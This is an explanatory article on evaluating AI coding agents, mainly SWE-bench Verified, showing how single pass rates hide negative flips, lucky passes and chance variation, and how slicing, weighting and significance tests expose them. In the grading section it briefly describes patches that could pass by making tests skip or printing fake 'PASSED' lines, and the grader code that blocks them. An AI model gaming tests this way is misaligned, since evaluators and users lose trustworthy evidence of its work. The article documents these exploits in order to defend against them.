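# How aggregate pass rates hide regressions and lucky passes in evaluations of AI agents

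## How an agent's pass rate is produced

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web or change records in a database. Researchers and companies compare agents by giving them a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. The share of tasks an agent completes is its pass rate. Leaderboards rank agents by pass rate, and companies quote it when they announce new models.

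A pass rate is an average of yes-or-no results, so it can stay level while an agent gets worse at some tasks, provided that the agent gets better at enough others. A "yes" may mean that the agent solved the task carefully, that it stumbled on a right solution, or that the checks missed a wrong one.

This section uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, as its example. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, in *SWE-bench* (2023), started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that also changed the project's tests. After they discarded those that did not install or run properly, 2,294 tasks remained. OpenAI, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), released a subset of 500, chosen from 1,699 tasks that 93 software developers had screened. This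 subset became the standard one, but the best agents now solve nearly all of its tasks. Vals AI's online leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, showed a top score of 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark. OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on it because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests reject correct solutions and some of the answers had appeared in models' training data. SWE-bench is still a good illustration of grading because its procedure is simple and its code is public.

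### From the issue to the patch

A task is one problem with a fixed starting state and a rule for success. One of the 500 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django compares each username with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should admit only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break. Two validators, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names, had this flaw. The human fix, which OpenAI reproduces, replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines.

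The agent receives the text of this report (the "issue") and the repository (all of the project's code) as it stood before the fix. Brand and Denain (2025) write in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that evaluators withhold the human fix and the tests used for grading. In the set-up that Epoch AI describes in *SWE-bench Verified*, the agent also has no network access, and the evaluators delete the later part of the repository's change history, where the agent could otherwise look up the human solution.

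The agent then works in a loop. The model produces an action, such as a command that searches the code for "UsernameValidator". The scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it, executes the command and returns the output. The model then uses that output to choose its next action. For the username task, the agent might find the file, open it, edit the two lines, try out a name with a line break at the end, and submit. One such attempt, from start to graded result, is a run. A run's trajectory is its full record, consisting of the model's messages, its tool calls and the environment's replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and uses "transcript" and "trajectory" as synonyms.

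A run can also end because the agent exhausts its budget. Epoch AI sets a limit of 2 million newly processed tokens (fragments of words) and a separate limit for text the model has already processed. If the agent exceeds either limit, Epoch AI grades the code as the agent left it.

An agent's pass rate depends heavily on its scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, CodeR. A pass rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and changing either one creates a new version of the agent for evaluation purposes. To compare models alone, the SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold that offers little more than a command line.

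### How SWE-bench grades the patch

The run's output is a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission has three fields: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. The submission does not include the trajectory, so how the agent arrived at its solution cannot affect the grade.

A grader decides whether a run passed. In SWE-bench, the grader is a program that runs tests, short pieces of code that call the software with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. The program restores the repository to its starting state, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch still does not apply after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the run scores zero.

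The tests fall into two groups:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check whether the agent has solved the reported problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the agent has broken something that used to work.

For the username task, a fail-to-pass test would submit a name with a trailing line break and expect Django to refuse it, while a pass-to-pass test would submit an ordinary name and expect Django to accept it. About 60% of tasks in the original benchmark have exactly one fail-to-pass test, but a few extreme cases, including one task with 1,633, raise the average to 9.1. Pass-to-pass tests, which check existing behaviour, are usually more numerous, with a median of 51 per task. But Brand and Denain point out that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request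 changed, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project can still pass.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a missing fail-to-pass test counts as a failure. The current grading code, documented in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, first sorts runs into full, partial and no resolution, where "partial" means that some but not all fail-to-pass tests pass and no test in the other group breaks. But it then marks a task as resolved only if the resolution is full. A patch that passes eight of nine fail-to-pass tests and breaks nothing therefore gets the same result as an empty file, as does a patch that solves the problem completely but breaks one old test.

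Some of the grader's code is meant to stop patches from passing without solving the problem. The grader counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as failed because, according to a comment in the code, a patch could otherwise earn full marks by causing all such tests to be skipped. It also checks the log against the exit status of the test command, since a patch could print its own "PASSED" lines.

### From single results to a percentage

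Let xᵢ be 1 if the run at task i passes and 0 if it fails. For N tasks with one run each,

pass rate = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

The SWE-bench leaderboard lists the pass rate as "% Resolved". With 500 tasks, each task counts for 0.2 percentage points, and the top score of 97.0% corresponds to 485 passes. If a run fails because the test environment broke, the task stays in the total and counts as a failure. Some evaluations use fewer than 500 tasks. Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and it notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477.

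With one run per task, the pass rate estimates pass@1, the chance that a single run at a task passes, averaged over tasks. Related measures, pass@k and pass^k, concern k runs at the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers compute pass@1 from a single run per task. Within a single run, some scaffolds generate several candidate solutions and submit the one that looks best. Brand and Denain therefore recommend watching the score from a single trajectory, which is closer to what a user of a coding tool experiences.

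The following table shows invented results for two versions of an agent on four tasks.

| Task | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Reject malformed usernames | pass | pass |
| Read dates from a file | pass | fail |
| Export a table | fail | pass |
| Sort search results | fail | fail |
| **Pass rate** | **50%** | **50%** |

Both versions score 50%, but they pass different tasks. The date task is a negative flip, a task that the old version passed and the new version fails. The new version is worse for anyone who uses the agent mainly to repair date handling, but the bottom row doesn't show this.

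Real leaderboards show the same pattern. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both have 79.6%, or 398 passes. On the 42 tasks that developers estimated would take one to four hours, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 76% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 50%. Gemini made up the 11-task difference on shorter tasks. An early comparison by Jimenez and colleagues reports how far two models' passes overlapped, although the models received the relevant files in a single prompt and did not work as agents. Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and a model called SWE-Llama solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did. SWE-Llama therefore solved roughly 53 tasks that Claude 2 did not.

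### Where the information goes

Turning an agent's trajectories into a pass rate loses information in two steps. The grader first reduces each run to a pass or a fail. The evaluator then averages these results over tasks, so the final percentage doesn't show which tasks the passes came from.

The detail lost by averaging is easy to recover if someone has kept the individual results. SWE-bench's software writes a separate report for every task, so comparing the reports from two runs is enough to find every negative flip. Reducing each run to a pass or fail is a more serious loss, because even a complete list of results omits the path the agent took and the cases the tests left out. Recovering these requires the trajectory, better tests, or both. Failed runs lose detail in the same way. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 failed under the written rule, although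 it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

Averaging hides version regressions, which are tasks or groups of tasks on which a new version of an agent does worse than the old one. For example, a company's support agent might handle refunds in foreign currencies correctly, then begin to get them wrong after the company gives it a newer model. Anthropic uses "regression" in this sense when it recommends "regression evals", collections of tasks that the agent already handles and on which its pass rate should stay near 100%.

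Programmers also use "regression" to mean a code regression, where an agent's change breaks existing software behaviour. For example, an agent might speed up a shop's checkout page but delete the line that applies discount codes. Identifying a code regression means comparing the software before and after a change, so it requires only one version of the agent. Pass-to-pass tests check for code regressions, and OpenAI calls them "regression tests". A code regression causes a version regression if a new version of the agent breaks an old function in a task that its predecessor passed and a test detects the break.

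Recording a run only as a pass or a fail hides lucky passes, which are passes that give poor evidence of ability. One of the two kinds is the false pass, in which the grader accepts a wrong or incomplete solution. For example, an agent asked to round prices to the nearest cent might write code that always rounds down. If the only hidden test uses 2.341, the code passes, because rounding down happens to give the right answer. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the tests in SWE-bench are often not thorough enough to reject such patches.

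In a weak-process pass, the solution is right but the agent reached it by blind retries, without checking, or in a disordered way. Another agent with the same rounding task might rewrite the line nine times without reading the error messages, then submit a correct ninth attempt without testing it. The term "Lucky Pass" comes from *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for weak-process passes. By its scoring method, 122 of 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks (10.7%) were lucky. Unlike a false pass, which leaves a fault in the software, a weak-process pass produces good code, but the agent may not do as well next time, which matters most where its mistakes are expensive or irreversible.

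### What the single number is good for

Evaluators have good reasons to keep using the pass rate despite what it omits. It is cheap to measure. At the prices on the Vals AI leaderboard, running the top-scoring agent on all 500 tasks cost about $645 ($1.29 per task), and running the second-place agent, which scored 0.6 points lower, cost about $50. Pass rates are also comparable, at least when evaluators hold the tasks and the scaffold fixed, and a reader can quickly rank 88 models by a single figure.

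Finally, a verdict based on tests is hard to dispute. Anthropic lists objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of code-based graders. Anyone can apply the same patch, run the same tests and check the verdict, which doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The people who wrote the tests wanted to protect their own project and had no stake in which agent would rank first.

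## How gains and losses cancel in an average

When a company replaces the model inside its agent and reruns the same benchmark, the change in pass rate reflects only the difference between the number of tasks the agent newly passes and the number it newly fails. To find both numbers, the company has to compare the two versions' results task by task.

Every task then falls into one of four groups. In the following invented example, a benchmark has 100 tasks and the pass rate rises from 70% to 71%.

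| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| **Old version fails** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The 10 tasks that only the new version passes are gains. The 9 that only the old version passes are losses, or negative flips. Let B be the number of tasks that both versions pass, G the number of gains, L the number of losses and N the number of tasks. The old version passes B + L tasks and the new version passes B + G, so

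change in pass rate = (B + G)/N − (B + L)/N = (G − L)/N.

In the example, the pass rate rises by (10 − 9)/100, or one percentage point. An upgrade with one gain and no losses would produce the same two pass rates, and so would one with 30 gains and 29 losses. Losses cannot exceed 29, because the new version fails only 29 tasks. In general, the number of losses cannot exceed the smaller of the old version's passes and the new version's failures.

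Because of this limit, few gains and losses can cancel when pass rates are high. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that passes 485 of the 500 tasks fails 15, so it has at most 15 negative flips. Two versions that each pass 250 tasks, however, could differ on all 500.

### What to divide the losses by

Researchers summarise losses as a negative flip rate, but they don't all divide by the same total. Dividing the 9 losses by all 100 tasks gives 9%, while dividing by the 70 tasks that the old version passed gives 12.9%. The 9% figure fits into the identity above because a pass rate is also a share of all tasks. The 12.9% figure is closer to the risk for somebody who relies on the agent for tasks it could already do. The two rates differ widely when the old version passed few tasks. If it passed 10 tasks out of 100 and the new version fails 9 of those, the negative flip rate is 9% or 90%, depending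 on the total used.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, calculate losses as a share of the answers that the old model got right. The figures that Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) report for image recognition in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* are consistent with dividing by all items. In one of their comparisons, a newer model learned the categories that an older one knew, plus some others. On the original categories, from the large photo collection ImageNet, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, yet 6.14% of the images went from right to wrong. For the error rate to fall by that much, about 9.4% must have gone from wrong to right. The losses were 8.2% of the images that the older model had classified correctly.

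Ricci and colleagues also report a relative rate, which compares the actual flip rate with the rate expected if the two models made their mistakes independently. Their numbers match an expected rate equal to the share of images the old model got right multiplied by the share the new model gets wrong. For the ImageNet comparison, this product is 16.6%, so the actual 6.14% is about 37% of it. In the 100-task example, independence would give 0.70 × 0.29, or about 20 losses, and the actual 9 are fewer than half of that. Successive versions tend to fail on the same things, but they still disagree a good deal.

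The idea of negative flips came from image recognition. According to Ricci and colleagues, Yan and colleagues formalised it in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), building on earlier work about "predictive churn", the tendency of retrained models to change their answers. Yan and colleagues also proposed reducing negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one only where the old one was right. Xie and colleagues extended the idea to language processing the same year in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. By 2024, researchers were also applying it to large language models. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model, to make a new version more compatible with its predecessor.

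### Flips in five model updates

Sheng and Lu counted negative flips in five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They ran each old and new model on six benchmarks: two of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), and two of short programming exercises (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model answered each question once and always chose the most probable next token, which makes the answers reproducible.

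The table shows their results for 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The gains in the last column follow from the identity and are approximate because the published score changes are rounded.

| Update | Change in score (points) | Right before | Losses | Losses as share of those right before | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | 428 |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 29.1% | 259 |
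| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 | 28.3% | 288 |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 | 27.4% | 520 |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 24.7% | 643 |

The Llama update barely changed the score, but about 536 of the 3,000 answers changed between right and wrong. The Gemma row is perhaps more surprising, because the new model scored 14 points higher but missed a quarter of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

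The five updates, each tested on six benchmarks, give 30 comparisons. The score fell in only one, but every comparison had at least 10 negative flips. The share of correct answers lost varied widely. On GSM8K, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lost 31 of 1,196 correct answers (2.6%). On MATH, the Mistral update lost 248 of 449, more than half, even though the score rose by 1.8 points. Some of the lost answers were surely lucky guesses, especially on GPQA, where the models scored little better than the 25% expected from random choice.

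Sheng and Lu tested several signals that might warn a company of flips in advance. One is the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by how much the probabilities they assign to the same text differ. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

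On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence reached 0.82 to 0.85, but on HumanEval it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, depending on the update. Comparing how the two versions rate the new model's text helped most often with code and the harder mathematics, but its effect was inconsistent even there. On HumanEval, it added 0.215 for Gemma and subtracted 0.112 for Mistral. No signal worked best for every benchmark and every update. The old model's low confidence identified the flips well on MMLU-Pro but hardly at all on HumanEval, so the flips were not simply the questions that the old model had found hard.

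These scores also depend on knowing which answers the old model got right. When Sheng and Lu did without that knowledge, as a company with live users would have to, confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

It is unclear how far this carries over to agents. The five updates involve open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the newest from April 2025, which answered questions or wrote short functions without tools. An agent that takes fifty steps has more points at which an update can cause a mistake, but also more chances to notice and fix mistakes. Most of the signals also require access to a model's internal values, which companies do not expose for closed models.

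### A measurement on coding agents

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents keep performing over many sessions in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. In one set-up, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on a synthetic software project for ten sessions. They scored its code with PyTest, a standard program for running Python tests, and separately scored how well the agent remembered the project.

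In the final session, Sonnet 4.6 had a PyTest score of 0.82, while the newer flagship, Opus 4.7, had 0.67. Opus 4.7 also scored lower on recall of project facts, at 0.64 against 0.74. But it was as good at keeping similar facts apart (0.93 against 0.92) and made smaller errors when keeping a running total. Averaging all these measures into one score would have made the marked fall in code quality harder to see.

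Sonnet and Opus are different product lines, and the models ran the project separately from the beginning, so this difference is not a drop after an upgrade. Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing an upgrade in an appendix, which compares Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 on matched versions of the project. The PyTest score fell from 0.87 to 0.65 and average recall from 0.82 to 0.68. When they told Opus 4.7 to read its files at least twice before answering a question, its recall rose to 0.91, above the older model's level, but its PyTest score only reached 0.70. Part of the regression thus came from instructions that no longer suited the model, and stronger instructions repaired that part, but most of the loss in code quality remained.

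In another experiment they did replace a model partway through, but only the one that wrote the agent's memory. For seven of the ten memory systems, moving from GPT-4o-mini to the newer gpt-6-luna hardly changed how many stored facts survived. For the other three, the average change was smaller than the spread between histories. All of these results are averages on synthetic material, without a count of the individual tests that flipped.

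### Reporting by slice

A complete list of flips is often too detailed to act on, and one new failure from a language model may mean very little. The overall score, however, is too coarse to show what went wrong. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at slices, which are groups of tasks that have something in common. Ma and colleagues had argued for this kind of testing in 2023. The new version fails the regression test if its pass rate drops below a threshold, such as the old version's pass rate, in at least one slice.

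Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example concern dates. The old version passes 16 of them. The new version loses 8 of those passes and gains 1, leaving 9. On the other 80 tasks, it gains 9 and loses 1, so the number of passes rises from 54 to 62.

| Slice | Old version | New version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (20 tasks) | 80% | 45% | −35 |
| Everything else (80 tasks) | 67.5% | 77.5% | +10 |
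| **All 100 tasks** | **70%** | **71%** | **+1** |

The losses are visible in the slices here because they share a subject and the evaluator happened to slice by subject. If the same 9 losses had been spread evenly across the benchmark, each slice would have shown about the same small gain as the total, because gains and losses cancel within a slice just as they do across the whole benchmark.

CASPER is meant to find useful slices automatically for coding agents that fix software issues. It runs the old version on all tasks and takes ten measurements from each run, mostly from the trajectory, such as the share of turns the agent spent on testing and the share of files in the human fix that the agent also edited. A search program then tries many ways of dividing the tasks, looking for slices in which the measurements are similar and nearly all tasks pass or nearly all fail. After a change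 to the agent, CASPER runs a few representative tasks from each slice and ranks the slices by how strongly the new measurements point towards failure. Muse and colleagues found that this ranking located regressed slices better than a random order, which helps when an evaluator can afford to rerun only part of the benchmark.

Preferring slices with uniform results also limits how much gains and losses can cancel. In a slice where the old version passed 19 of 20 tasks, at most one gain can offset the losses. If it passed all 20, no gains are possible, and the slice's pass rate falls by exactly the share of tasks lost. The "regression evals" that Anthropic recommends use this principle, although chance can also only lower the score of such a slice. A weakness of CASPER's slices is that they reflect the agent's behaviour rather than the user's needs. A slice could mix payment bugs with typos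 in a help page because the agent approached both in the same way.

Evaluators can also slice results by the kinds of risk that matter to a business. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial that did this with several versions of Claude. Functions for database queries and authentication stayed stable, while tasks that required structured JSON data drifted. Sonnet 4, for instance, wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. The trial is too small to estimate any rates, but in it one category regressed between versions while another stayed stable.

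In simulations for *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a test on the pooled results was best at detecting a decline that affected all groups of questions equally. A test that looked for the largest drop in any one group did better when only one group got worse. Evaluators rarely know beforehand which kind of decline they will face, so they have a reason to report both overall and per-group results.

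### When the mix of tasks changes

The identity holds only if both versions are tested on the same tasks. If the mix of tasks differs, the overall pass rate can move in the opposite direction from the pass rate in every slice.

The mix of short and long tasks in a benchmark can strongly affect an agent's pass rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports success on a tool-use task at several lengths. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all runs with two or four steps, 20% of those with eight, and 7% of those with sixteen. At these rates, it would score 53.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of two-step and sixteen-step tasks, but 90.7% if nine tenths of the tasks had two steps and the rest had sixteen. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent whose success rate varies with task length.

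Now suppose a company tests its agent on two samples of real requests, one from before an upgrade and one from after. The numbers are again invented.

| Requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 38 of 40 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Long | 24 of 60 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| **All** | **62 of 100 (62%)** | **78 of 100 (78%)** |

The new version is worse at both short and long requests, but its overall pass rate is 16 points higher because four fifths of its sample was easy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise if users change what they ask for, or if benchmark maintainers remove hard tasks between releases.

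Applying the same mix of requests to both versions prevents this reversal. With half short and half long requests, the old version scores 67.5% and the new version 60%. Because the new version does worse on both kinds of request, its average is lower under any fixed mix. Choosing the mix is still a judgement, and it affects both totals.

### Tasks that matter more than others

An ordinary pass rate gives every task the same weight. This is convenient for a leaderboard, but it means that if an agent starts failing one task by deleting a customer's records and starts passing another by aligning a table correctly, its pass rate stays the same.

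An evaluator can give each task a weight in proportion to the harm of failing it. The identity then becomes

change in weighted pass rate = (weight of gains − weight of losses) / total weight.

Suppose one of the 9 losses among the 100 tasks is a database migration that must not destroy data. If that task has a weight of 20 and all others a weight of 1, the total weight is 119. The gains weigh 10 and the losses weigh 28, so the weighted pass rate drops by about 15 points, from 74.8% to 59.7%. The upgrade breaks even when the migration has a weight of 2, and it lowers the weighted pass rate at any higher weight.

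Someone has to pick the weights, and few people could defend 20 over 15. Weights also still permit cancelling, because enough small gains could again offset the lost data. For tasks where no number of small gains would make up for a failure, a separate list that the new version must pass is easier to justify. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar list, a small, frozen set of high-value cases drawn from core workflows and past failures. The company reruns the set whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the documents that the system searches, and compares the results with earlier ones to help decide whether to keep the change or roll it back.

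### Whether the net gain is what matters

One could object that it doesn't matter which tasks each version solves. If the new version solves 71 tasks and the old one 70, the new version is better. Every upgrade of a complex system breaks something, so a company that accepted no losses would never upgrade.

The objection is right only if the benchmark resembles the work the agent will actually do, failures do about as much harm wherever they occur, and nobody has arranged their work around the old version's strengths. Someone choosing a first coding agent for varied, low-stakes jobs is roughly in this position. For that person, a gain on one task makes up for a loss on another, so the pass rate is the right number to use.

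The last condition usually fails when an agent is already in use. People learn what it can do and stop checking that part of its work, and they build workarounds for what it gets wrong. A new failure then occurs in work that nobody is checking, while a new success may replace a workaround that took little effort. Ricci and colleagues similarly warn that new errors can disrupt later processing steps even as average performance improves. The losses may also affect different people than the gains do.

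Preventing losses can raise the overall error rate, though in image models it does not always do so. On ImageNet, Ricci and colleagues found that ordinary retraining with additional categories produced a negative flip rate of 9.15% and an overall error rate of 32.88%. One variant of Yan and colleagues' method lowered the negative flip rate to 7.55% but raised the error rate to 34.70%. ELODI, which trains a single model to imitate a group of models, lowered both, to 7.61% and 32.13%.

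A company could instead keep both versions and send each request to the one more likely to succeed. In the 100-task example, perfect routing would solve 80 tasks (61 + 9 + 10), because at least one version solves each of them. Sheng and Lu tried a modest form of this. They judged the risk of each request by comparing the two versions, and sent the riskiest 10% back to the old model. After the Gemma update, this repaired 5 of the 17 flips on HumanEval and raised the score by 1.8 points. After the Llama update, it repaired 8 of 26 on MBPP, but the score stayed the same because the old model failed 8 tasks that the new one would have solved. After the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, it repaired 12 of 45 on GSM8K, but the score fell by 0.3 points. Sheng and Lu picked the warning signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose one in advance could expect to do somewhat worse.

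## Telling a real regression from chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next even if nothing has changed. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, compare this to "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which pass or fail unpredictably on the same code. Any list of negative flips therefore mixes real regressions with flips due to chance. To judge the list, an evaluator needs to know how many negative flips would appear between two runs of the old version.

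### Flips from an unchanged agent

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p, and an evaluator runs it twice. The probability of a negative flip, a pass followed by a failure, is p(1 − p), and a gain is equally likely. This probability is zero for a task that the agent always or never passes, peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and is still 0.09 when p = 0.9.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and an agent always passes 350 of them, never passes 50, and passes each of the other 100 half the time. Its expected score is 80%. If the unchanged agent runs twice, there will be on average 100 × 0.25 = 25 negative flips and 25 gains. About 6% of the tasks it passed in the first run will therefore fail in the second. The score changes far less because the gains and losses mostly cancel. The standard deviation (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of the difference between the two scores is √50,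 or about 7 tasks, which is 1.4 points.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the median pair of identical runs disagreed on 13% of tasks. Identical runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks disagreed on 6% to 8%. On the hard tasks, swapping the scaffold also changed 13% of results, no more than a rerun did, while swapping the model changed 26%.

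*SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of one agent on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Each run solved about 54 tasks (17.3% to 18.7%), but the six runs together solved 98 different tasks.

In the earlier 100-task example, 19% of the results changed, with 10 gains and 9 losses. That is only a little more than Liu and Han saw in reruns of hard tasks, so the 9 losses alone are weak evidence of a regression.

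### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason and colleagues published the largest measurement of this kind in February 2026. They tested three open models in two scaffolds at two settings each, and ran every combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trajectories in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so comparing its worst run with its best would have shown a five-point improvement even though nothing had changed.

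The two settings concerned temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so identical runs should in theory give identical results, but the same Qwen agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding errors in a model's arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny error can change which token is most probable. Setting the temperature to 0 to get stable results can also make the agent worse. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the other scaffold, nano-agent.

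Runs with identical setups diverge early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of trajectories first differed at the 5th token at normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Because the model reads its own earlier text before each new step, a small difference can lead it to run a different search, open a different file and finally write a different patch.

One Django task asked for a way to loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. They diverged at the 94th, where one run went on to search for the class and the other to check the source code. The first run then searched inside one file, and the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first put the new method where it broke Python's syntax, and only the second passed. One pair of runs can't prove that the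 difference in wording caused the failure, but it shows that an agent can both pass and fail the same task even without deliberate randomness.

The variation in an agent's scores gives an estimate of the number of chance flips. If tasks vary independently, the variance of the number of passes in one run is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the agent's probability of passing a task. This sum is also the expected number of negative flips between two runs of the same agent. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks. The square of 7.5 is about 56, so a typical agent in their experiment would show roughly 56 negative flips between two runs.

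They also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real difference. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run's score and Δ the true difference between two versions. The number of full benchmark runs each version needs is

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, the formula gives 8.8, so each version needs 9 runs. Detecting a 1-point difference takes four times as many runs, 36 per version, or 18,000 attempts on 500 tasks. The steadiest agents in the study, with σ = 0.7, would need 8 runs to detect 1 point, and the least steady, with σ = 1.8, would need 51.

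None of these agents averaged more than 64%, and their scaffolds never shortened the conversation, though most commercial scaffolds do. Stronger agents have fewer tasks that they pass on some runs and fail on others. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code three times on the 45 hardest tasks, and it passed 36, 37 and 36. The formula applies to any agent, but each evaluator has to measure σ for their own.

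### Testing the net change

When each version has run once on every task, the standard tool is McNemar's test. It ignores tasks on which the versions agree, because those don't show which version is better. If neither version is better overall, each remaining task is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed gains and losses. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

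*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) compared two ways of instructing an agent on 43 tasks. The results differed on 6 tasks, and all 6 favoured the same method. If each difference were equally likely to favour either method, the chance of all six agreeing would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, which gives p = 0.031. With five such tasks, p would have been 0.063. A comparison with fewer than six differing results can therefore never be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

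On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 30 losses and 20 gains lower the score by 2 points, but p is about 0.20. With 40 losses and 20 gains, the drop is 4 points and p is about 0.013. As a rule of thumb, the gap between gains and losses has to exceed twice the square root of their sum for p to fall below about 0.05. In the 100-task example, 10 gains and 9 losses are the most even split possible for 19 changed results, so p = 1.

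Two runs on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks disagreed on about 6 of them, so they calculated that a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

A significant result can still be a false alarm. In the second round of Liu and Han's tests on the 445 tasks, a scaffold called OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, with p = 0.024 after correction for the number of comparisons. In the first round, the two scaffolds had been within 0.2 points of each other. With both rounds combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. If Liu and Han had run only the second round, they would have reported an effect of the scaffold.

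McNemar's test needs one result per task from each version, so repeated runs call for another method. The usual choice is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data:

1. For every task, average the results of each version over its runs and subtract the old average from the new. A task that went from 3 passes in 4 runs to 1 in 4 gets −0.5.
2. Draw 500 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
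3. Do this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.
4. If the range excludes zero, the pass rate has probably changed.

The evaluator has to draw whole tasks, with all their runs. Five runs of one task share its difficulty, so they provide less information than single runs of five tasks would. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used fifteen tasks with five runs each, and treating all 75 runs as independent would have made the intervals about 1.5 times too narrow. More runs per task also can't fully make up for having few tasks. *OpenGameEval* (2026) used 16 runs per task, but with 84 tasks it couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than 9.2 points between a typical pair of models.

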